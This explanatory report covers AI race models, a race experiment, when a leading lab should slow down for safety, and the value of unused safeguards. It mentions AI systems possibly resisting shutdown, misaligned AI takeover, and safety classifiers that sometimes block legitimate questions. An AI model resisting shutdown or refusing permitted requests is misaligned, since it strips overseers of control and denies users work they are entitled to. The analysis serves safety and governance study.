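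These percentages are less informative than they look because Gan didn't measure how strongly the AI market rewards speed. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, calculated how much of that discounting and the hazard externality can explain, and attributed the rest to the prize. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize's average contribution falls to 44 percent and the hazard externality matters more. The firmer conclusion is that neither reason alone produces racing at close to 50 percent.

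The number of labs has a large effect on how much they race and on the risk of catastrophe. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each puts in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81 percent. This calculation assumes that, for a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. If each extra lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may not race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

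One lab can't do much by slowing down alone. If it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of its researchers' model, in which rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount. With three labs, this is the threshold above which a small act of restraint slows the others and below which it makes them speed up.

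### Spending a safety discovery on speed

So far this report has treated safety research as either a fixed share of compute or something that happens in the background. Robert Trager, a researcher on AI governance, and several colleagues have built models in which developers choose how much to invest in it. Each developer divides its resources between performance, which raises its chance of winning the race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. After a safety discovery, a developer can keep its spending the same and benefit from the lower risk, or it can move resources from safety to performance until the risk returns to its earlier level. The second response is called risk compensation, and drivers do the same if they respond to better brakes by driving faster.

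Armstrong's two teams illustrate when this happens. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 can maintain safety of 0.25. If a discovery halves the speed lost to each precaution, repeating the calculation gives the leader safety of 0.5, twice as much as before for the same total loss of speed.

Suppose a different discovery adds 5 percentage points to every team's chance of success, whatever precautions it takes. The follower can now take the same gamble with fewer precautions, so the leader has to drop some of its own to stay ahead. The leader's total safety is still 0.25, because the whole benefit has gone into speed. If the discovery adds 10 points, the follower runs out of precautions to drop, and the leader keeps 5 of those points as added safety. So when teams compete, research that reduces how much precautions slow a team down may improve safety more than research that makes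 every system a little safer regardless of precautions. This result comes from one particular model, but it is a reason to care about the safety tax as well as the amount of safety knowledge.

Gan's three labs also offset part of the benefit of safety improvements by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the labs don't change their behaviour, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction.

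A safety discovery would increase the total risk only if labs responded by adding more risk than the discovery removed. That doesn't happen in any of Gan's cases. Even when safety research is twice as productive and the labs put as much into capability research as the model allows, the probability of catastrophe falls to 44 percent. Requiring every lab to put more compute into safety research has a similar result. With 25 percent of compute in safety research, the labs put the other 75 percent into capability research, and the probability is 54 percent.

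That last case leaves nothing for customers, which shows how Gan's assumptions exaggerate the response. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the transition, so diverting chips from customers costs them nothing. A real lab would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and would probably speed up less. On the other hand, these models leave out some ways safety work makes racing easier, such as giving a lab's staff and investors the confidence to go faster.

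### Making compute cheaper or dearer

Governments can influence a race by changing what developers pay for compute. A tax on chips reduces how much compute each developer can buy, and a subsidy increases it. Either policy could increase or reduce safety, because developers use compute for both safety research and capability.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below a critical threshold, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety research alongside its capability research. They can make it more dangerous if there are more firms than that. A tax on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few leading labs. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

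In 2023, Trager, Mckay Jensen and Nicholas Emery-Xu modelled how the price of compute affects safety. In their model, when developers are equally matched, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, presumably because the developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to hurry. A smaller subsidy usually helps if the developer is much more worried about safety than its rivals. If the developer is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

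This result complicates the case for supporting the most careful lab, because that lab has to be much more careful than the others, and a government would have trouble telling a large difference from a small one. A subsidy that pays only for safety research avoids part of the problem, but a lab can respond by moving its own money to capability research, which is another case of risk compensation. A public project might be harder to divert. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that puts safety before speed could improve the outcome in the model and encourage private firms to be more careful.

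### What people did in a race experiment

Models of this kind assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

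In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned the player more in that round whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

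The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 percent. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take didn't predict their choices either. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

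The finding in the title comes from an unplanned analysis. In the fullest statistical model, when both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. Each step behind raised the odds by about 34 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe into 57 percent. The evidence for this is weak, because the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead tended to choose it again. A simpler version of the analysis, which gives one average effect of position, also points slightly in that direction.

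A rival's last move was a better predictor. Players who had chosen Safe had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of switching when the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the researchers' planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the effect is smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). All these factors together explain very little of why people chose as they did.

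The setback in this game also hits only the winner, whereas the race models are mostly about a disaster that hits everyone, so the experiment can't test Tan's prediction that people would ignore a shared disaster. Its most useful evidence is that people seem to copy both a rival's recklessness and its caution, which is roughly what Fudenberg and Koh need for two firms to hold each other back.

### Where the models agree

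In all the models where a disaster would hurt everyone and the winner gains most, firms that choose separately go faster or take fewer precautions than they would if they chose together, provided the incentive to win is strong enough. Fudenberg and Koh show, though, that separate firms can sometimes reach the safe outcome by watching each other. Adding competitors usually raises the risk as well. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, adding teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

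A greater danger doesn't slow the race in Tan's model, but it can in the RAND model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. Most of this difference comes down to whether a rival would respond to restraint. The prospect of a larger disaster gives labs a reason to stop only if each believes the others will stop when it does.

They also seem to disagree about openness. More information is dangerous for Armstrong's teams, because once they learn how close the race is, they can only decide how many precautions to drop. It usually helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which can respond when they learn that a rival has sped up and so have less to gain from cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic because frontier labs change their plans all the time, but a lab that learns it is nearly level with a rival just before an important release may behave more like one of Armstrong's teams.

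The sizes of the effects depend almost entirely on assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the prize to fit an assumed amount of racing. Nobody has measured enmity, the value of coming first or how fast safety research reduces the hazard, so a lab can't use any of these models to calculate its best safety share.

Rivals' responses change the earlier answer about who should give up compute. A lab acting alone can move chips from serving customers to safety research and keep its lead, but it loses some revenue. If it takes the chips from capability research instead, it loses some of its lead and gets only part of the benefit of a common slowdown, unless its rivals can see what it has done and choose to follow.

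## Deciding when to spend a lead on safety

A developer spends its lead on safety when it deliberately slows its capability research, lets rivals gain some months on it, and uses the time for safety work. In Armstrong's formula for two teams, a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, but a real leader also has to choose when to spend that lead. It may learn little if it slows down while its models are still weak, but waiting too long may leave it with no lead.

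To decide when to spend its lead on safety, a developer needs to estimate how far ahead it is and how fast its rivals are gaining. It also needs to list the safety work it would do in the extra months and judge which level of AI capability would make that work most useful. It should decide in advance what will trigger the slowdown, because a company about to release its best model will find reasons to wait until after the release.

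### Measuring the lead

Outsiders usually estimate a lead by comparing released models, but labs also have stronger models that they use only internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the recent acceleration in AI shows up only when people count these internal models. A lab that compares its own internal model with a rival's public one will overestimate its lead if the rival also has a stronger model it hasn't released.

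The size of the lead also depends on who the rival is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2020 paper on growth and existential risk, argued for a large national lead over China in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. One American lab can't spend a national lead alone. If it stops and another American lab carries on, the country keeps whatever lead the second lab has, and the first lab only loses its place. All the American labs near the front would have to slow down.

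A lead can also disappear suddenly. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years Western labs' better algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times bigger. But he thought the labs' security was so weak that China could steal those algorithms, or the finished models. A lab that wants to be able to slow down later may therefore gain more from better security than from another month of progress that its rivals can copy.

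### A nine-month lead

Suppose a lab is nine months ahead, measured in months of its own normal progress, and its rival gains one month on it every three months. The lab stops capability research for six months to work on safety. It loses six months by standing still, and two more because the rival is faster:

9 − 6 − 6/3 = 1

The lab restarts with a one-month lead, and the rival catches up three months later, nine months after the stop began. If the lab had never stopped, the rival would have needed 27 months to catch up.

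More generally, let L be the lead in months, P the length of the stop in months and c the number of months the rival gains each month. The rival draws level after (L − P)/c months, provided that the stop ends before then. Here c is one third, so each month of stopping shortens the lab's time ahead by three months. The loss is larger when the rival gains more slowly, because the lead would have lasted longer.

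A partial slowdown uses up less of the lead. If the lab works at half speed for six months, it loses three months by slowing down and two to the faster rival, which leaves it four months ahead. But its next models are delayed by only three months, so its safety researchers gain half as much time as a full six-month pause would give them.

These figures assume that the rival moves at the same speed whatever the leader does. If half of the rival's progress came from copying the leader, and that half stopped as soon as the leader did, the rival would make four months of progress instead of eight in those six months. The leader would still be five months ahead. In practice the rival would slow down more gradually, because it would still have some of the leader's earlier work to copy.

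### What the extra months are for

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead mainly for the period when AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He thought the leader might have to delay by six months in the middle of that period to make sure its systems were safe, or move a large fraction of its compute to alignment. He called this "cashing in" part of the lead. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for such a delay, unlike a two-month lead.

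He also argued that a lead of only months might give a country a decisive military advantage, which makes it harder to believe that the leader would use its lead for safety. A government that shared this view would see every month of delay as a risk to national survival, even with the two-year lead he hoped for. He dismissed an international safety treaty as "fanciful" for a similar reason, since each side would be too tempted to break it.

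In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes strategies for different amounts of time and political will, along with a Plan E for when almost nobody is trying.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries together | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly under control |
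| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Use the lead that the government secures for a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the company's lead on safety, then quickly hand the work over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | No slowdown to rely on | Use limited compute to reduce the risk and prepare for a handover that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

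Greenblatt estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75 percent risk under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and the plans differ in political will as well as time, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of extra time alone. He nevertheless recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, which depend on people inside the companies.

The lab with a nine-month lead is at the top of the range for Plan C. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough research notes, describes how such a lab might use the time. The lab would mainly work on making its AI systems trustworthy and competent enough to take over safety research. It would have those systems do as much safety work as people could check. Some could also work on gaining more time, for example by designing ways to verify an international agreement or demonstrating dangers that might persuade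 governments to act.

The lab should not spend its whole lead before the handover. The AI systems that take over will need some time to build their successors carefully, and they can't do that if a less careful rival is about to overtake them. The month left in the example may be too little. Even a lab that follows the roadmap would be taking a very large risk. According to the notes, the most likely result is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, because a lab can't improve safety much in a few months.

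### A year or two, or many years

Amodei is more optimistic about what a short delay can achieve. He wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed getting that time mostly by having companies slow down together. He expected that developers could do this without losing their commercial advantage and without the United States losing its lead. A leader that can arrange a coordinated slowdown doesn't have to spend its lead to gain the time.

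In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can make the risks of AI "very small" if they make the right choices. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He does not expect researchers to be confident within a year or two that they can align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research.

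Lifland therefore wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, he would want American labs to go as slowly as they could without losing to China. He reads Amodei as relying on a slowdown inside the United States, though he notes that Amodei doesn't say so outright.

Amodei and Lifland may disagree less about a year's delay than it seems. Amodei could be right that a year or two would help a lot, and Lifland could also be right that it would leave the danger far too high. Reducing a risk from 40 percent to 20, for example, would be a great improvement but would still leave a large risk. Their disagreement matters most for what the leader does next. If a year is enough, American labs may be able to delay that long and still be ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s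 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US advantage over China is large enough for reasonable precautions. But if the job takes ten years, no lead will be long enough, and the main use of a pause is to gain time for negotiations.

### When a month buys the most

Amodei's argument about the weak models of 2023 implies that a lab should save its lead until its models are more informative. The lab in the worked example can calculate what it would give up by waiting, because the last column shows the longest full stop it could make before the rival drew level.

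| When the stop begins | Lead at that time | Longest possible stop |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 9 months | 6.75 months |
| In 6 months | 7 months | 5.25 months |
| In 12 months | 5 months | 3.75 months |
| In 18 months | 3 months | 2.25 months |

Waiting a year reduces the time available for safety work by three months. The wait is worthwhile only if a month of safety work then achieves at least 1.8 times as much as it would today. After an 18-month wait, it has to achieve three times as much. Such gains are possible if AI systems do most of the research and the problems come with a score, as they did for the nine copies of Claude. If people have to judge the research slowly, a month of work may not achieve even twice as much.

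The AI 2040 roadmap gives a more exact version of the argument for waiting. By default, the lab should stop improving its AI when the AI is capable enough that it could take over both AI research and safety research if it were also aligned. Up to that point, every improvement makes the AI more useful for safety work, and the notes assume that people can keep it under control. Beyond that point, the danger grows, while people's ability to check the AI's results probably limits the pace of safety research.

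The lab should stop sooner if it may lose control of its systems before they reach that level, although according to the notes, some of this risk is worth accepting to have more time later. A lab with an unusually long lead has time to stop both early and late. Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If China's progress depends mostly on stolen or leaked American work, the American labs lose almost none of their lead by slowing down, and they could match the speed that China would reach alone.

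Saving the lead is risky because the lab has to recognise the right moment and then actually stop. It also gives up the advantage that Gan found in doing safety research early. A lab could reduce the risk by moving some compute from customers to safety now and stopping completely later.

### Setting the trigger

A trigger needs something to measure, a threshold and an action that follows. The roadmap notes predict that companies without a trigger will go past sensible stopping points and gradually hand over control to AI systems without ever deciding to. Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, and METR's investigation in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold.

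A small METR team compared internal test scores for released and unreleased models with records of training compute and staffing, read staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani quote its finding that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It found no shortage of computing power or data holding the company back.

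The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

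METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Still, the result was well above some experts' expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one.

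Anthropic had described the same trend more cautiously in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

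A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a company can use it to report that it is still below a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

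METR published this review on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date of the models. At twice its old speed, Anthropic could have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. A useful threshold therefore has to be well below the level at which the lab needs to stop, to leave time to argue about the measurement. It would also help if an outsider decided when the lab had crossed the threshold.

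The lab also has to decide what it will do when the trigger is met. Mowshowitz reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, of ways in which the company was racing. One item is the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A rigid rule could indeed force a lab to spend its lead when the extra time would achieve little. But a lab that keeps full flexibility has no trigger, because its managers can weigh any warning against their other goals.

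### Reasons not to slow down

Some people think a developer with a lead in AI should never use it to slow down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei takes this argument seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

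As a rough calculation, suppose future AI could prevent half of the approximately 60 million deaths that occur each year. A six-month delay would then lead to 15 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about 0.2 percentage points. So the argument against a delay works for someone who thinks such a disaster is extremely unlikely, or that six months of safety work would hardly change its probability, but not for someone who accepts anything close to Greenblatt's estimates and thinks the time would be useful.

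Another objection is that a leader loses its influence along with its lead. According to Calvin, Anthropic said in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this and some other incidents better. In his second essay, he writes that a company that isn't the leader can still draw others towards safer practices, though less powerfully, and admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, calling this infeasible and undesirable.

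The notes for the roadmap seriously consider having a company stop improving its AI and let itself be overtaken, which almost no company would choose to do. The company could then put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever moved ahead. The size of the sacrifice would also show governments that the company meant its warnings. The plan fails if the new leader ignores the research, though the notes add that a company has a selfish reason to believe the new leader would.

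Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the leader decide. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's call to slow down. Karpf's doubt applies most strongly to a joint slowdown, which would leave the leader in front. A leader that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up, so its motives are easier to trust.

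### Whether labs spend their leads

Anthropic has twice held back a model it could have released. The first was the original version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and soon had far more users than any other chatbot company. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Anthropic probably gave up its best chance to lead the consumer market with this decision. Its researchers got some months to study a strong model, and the public race between chatbots may have started about half a year later than it could have. The delay lasted only until another company was ready. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, studying the still weaker model of 2022 was a poor use of a lead, even if the decision did delay the race.

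In spring 2026, Anthropic at first limited a model called Claude Mythos to selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws in software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In early June the company released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to everyone, and kept the latest version of Mythos for customers it had vetted. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt suggests the restriction was probably somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution.

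The organisations with early access had roughly two months to repair their software. Anthropic gave up sales during that time, and Amodei lists the delay among the decisions that were costly to the company. But within about two weeks of the release, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the government about a way around the extra safeguards on Fable 5. That led to the export controls under which Anthropic suspended both models. The two months gave defenders a head start, but evidently didn't give Anthropic enough time to make a public version that was hard to misuse.

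Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow research. Anthropic could still use Mythos to build the next model while customers waited for it. METR's finding that the company doubled its speed covers the same year. Calvin also lists deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, which Amodei describes as ordinary business from before he called for a slowdown. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. That may be true of its sales, but there is little public evidence that it had slowed its capability research by the autumn of 2026.

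Anthropic's newest commitment comes closer to doing so. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days between developing a more capable model and using it for AI research and development. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the automation of office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

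In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and then train a better model. Even the four weeks that the 14-day rule might gain would use up only about a tenth of a lab's nine-month lead.

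## Paying for safeguards that may never be used

Developers spend some of their safety compute and time preparing for dangers that may never arrive. A company may build filters against a kind of misuse that nobody attempts, or governments may spend years creating the means to stop AI development and never use them. A safeguard that is never used can still be worthwhile, though critics may say the money was wasted. It insures people against an unlikely loss and lets them put off a decision until they know more. It may also deter someone from causing the harm, and its builders may learn something or produce a design that other developers can adopt.

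### Insurance against an unlikely loss

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and there is a 2 percent chance that people will need it. If they do, it prevents 60 percent of a loss of 100. On average it saves

0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2

so it is worth buying. It will also stand idle 98 times out of 100, which means its buyers should expect never to use it. If they don't, that is very weak evidence that they overestimated the danger. A long quiet period is better evidence. If the chance of needing the safeguard were 10 percent every year, ten years would pass without a need only 35 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if the yearly chance were 2 percent. After a quiet decade, the owners have some reason to lower their estimate of the danger.

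The calculation assumes that the owners would use the safeguard. If there is only an even chance that they would, the safeguard saves 0.6 on average, which is less than its cost. To break even, they have to be at least 83 percent likely to use it. They would be making that decision in an emergency, when experts may disagree about the evidence and a rival may be close behind. Companies do sometimes stop. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But OpenAI stopped only after the break-in, and preventing an irreversible harm would require acting on weaker evidence.

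Other assumptions also change the result. In the timing rows below, the need is equally likely to arise at any point in the next ten years.

| Assumption about a safeguard that costs 1 | Average saving |
|---|---|
| It is ready now and its owners will certainly use it | 1.2 |
| There is an even chance that its owners use it | 0.6 |
| It takes a year to build and they order it now | 1.08 |
| It takes a year to build and they order it a year from now | 0.96 |
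| It is ready now but goes out of date after five years | 0.6 |
| People relax because they have it, so the chance of needing it rises to 3 percent | 0.8 |
| It deters somebody, so the chance of needing it falls to 1 percent | 1.6 |

One example is the escape tower on crewed Soyuz rockets, a small rocket on top that can pull the capsule clear. On a normal flight the tower falls away unused a few minutes after launch. It has pulled a crew off the launch pad once, in September 1983, when a fire broke out shortly before lift-off. The fire had burned through the cables that should have triggered the tower automatically, so controllers sent the command by radio. The capsule got away seconds before the rocket exploded, and both cosmonauts survived.

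Anyone judging the tower by its record in 1982 would have called it dead weight. The rescue also nearly failed, because people had trouble switching on the tower's engine, which then worked perfectly. A safeguard powerful enough to help in an emergency can also do harm if it goes off at the wrong time. In December 1966, after a cancelled launch, a tower fired by mistake on an uncrewed Soyuz. It set the rocket on fire, and the explosion killed at least one person on the ground.

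### Waiting for a warning

A safeguard that takes a year to build is no use to someone who orders it when the danger is three months away. But someone who waits for a warning orders the safeguard only 2 percent of the time. If the warning always came a year ahead, she would gain 1.18 on average by waiting, compared with 0.2 by building now. In this example, waiting is the better choice if the chance of a full year's warning is more than about 17 percent. The argument for building in advance therefore depends on warnings being short.

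She could also pay in advance for the slow parts only. Suppose the design and legal work take nine months and cost 0.2, while construction takes three months and costs 0.8. If she pays for the slow parts now and can count on three months' warning to build the rest, she spends 0.216 on average and gains about 0.98. That is nearly five times what she would gain by building everything now. False alarms would reduce the advantage, because she would sometimes pay for construction she didn't need.

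### Keeping a choice open

Economists call the value of being able to act later option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced one version of it for decisions about land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest case. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Nobody can undo the development, and by the second period the owner will know which use is worth more. If she preserves the land now, she can still choose either use later. The value of choosing with that knowledge is

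E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is her average result if she chooses after learning the facts. The second is her result if she commits today to whichever use looks better on average. The difference can't be negative, because she can always ignore what she learns.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building the factory now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the ability to wait is worth about $173. Fisher argued that this measure and his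 own are equivalent. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) later distinguished them. Arrow and Fisher's measures the value of learning to someone who preserves the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of preserving it when learning is possible.

The ability to stop AI development has a similar value. Suppose that going ahead has an 80 percent chance of turning out well, which is worth 10, and a 20 percent chance of turning out badly, which costs 30. If nobody can stop later, going ahead is worth

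0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

on average, which is better than the 0 from never starting. If people can go ahead, find out which case they are in and stop in time, it is worth 8. The ability to stop is therefore worth 6, although four times out of five nobody would use it.

That 6 is also the average loss avoided, so it would be a mistake to count it once as insurance and again as option value. The two values differ for someone more worried, who puts the loss from a bad outcome at 50. For her, going ahead without a way to stop is worth −2 on average, so it would be sensible to refuse. With a way to stop, going ahead is worth 8 again, so the ability to stop is worth 8, all of it from benefits she would otherwise have given up. So people who want the benefits of AI also have a reason to pay for the means to halt it.

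Fisher points out that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. In the example, the ability to stop would be worth nothing if clear signs of danger appeared only once AI systems could resist a shutdown. If the signs came in time in half of the bad cases, it would be worth 3 instead of 6.

The original result also assumes that information about the consequences arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". The assumption fits AI poorly if Amodei is right that researchers learn about dangerous systems mainly by studying strong ones. A halt would then also stop some of that learning, which is a reason to go ahead while keeping a way to stop, rather than halt early and wait to find out more.

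Option value can even be an argument against buying a safeguard now, since the money is hard to recover too. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that governments that wait to act on climate change may avoid unnecessary costs, but the warming in the meantime is also irreversible. The guide cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates right, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Few other studies have measured option value. For AI, too, the chance and size of a catastrophe probably matter more to the budget than any adjustment for option value.

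### Deterring somebody else

A deterrent can fully serve its purpose without being used. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which the United States and China threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects if these become too dangerous. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares works. If the threat is enough to keep progress slow, each country gets the benefit it paid for without sabotaging anything.

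For this deterrent to work, each country has to see what the other is building and be able to disrupt it before the other gains a decisive advantage. The labs' security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government in. A lab that improves its security to protect its lead could therefore weaken the deterrent. Barnett and Scher consider the arrangement dangerous and rate its risk of war as high.

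Monitoring is a milder deterrent. A developer that expects inspectors to notice a secret training run within days has little reason to start one. But inspectors can't deter a developer that doesn't know about them, or one that doubts anybody would act on their report. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a deterrent worked, because nothing would have happened anyway if nobody was planning any harm.

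### Anthropic's protections of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. The protections were meant to reduce the risk of a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below a certain level of capability.

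According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting AI Safety Level 3 protections in place when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't require them, because it expected that models in the near future might. It wanted to develop and test the protections before relying on them.

The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

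Anthropic found that the classifiers only moderately increased the compute needed to run the model, though they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. It also kept the right to remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model was below the danger level. This limited the harm of adding protections that proved unnecessary, because the company could switch them off within weeks. If it left out protections that were needed, it couldn't take back any weapon instructions the model gave.

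Nine months later, Anthropic still couldn't say whether its models needed the protections. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that waited for proof before adding the protections would have released a series of stronger models without them.

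Unlike an escape tower, these classifiers are in use every day, but nobody knows whether they have ever stopped a person who could have gone on to build a weapon. Their record therefore can't show whether they were worth the cost.

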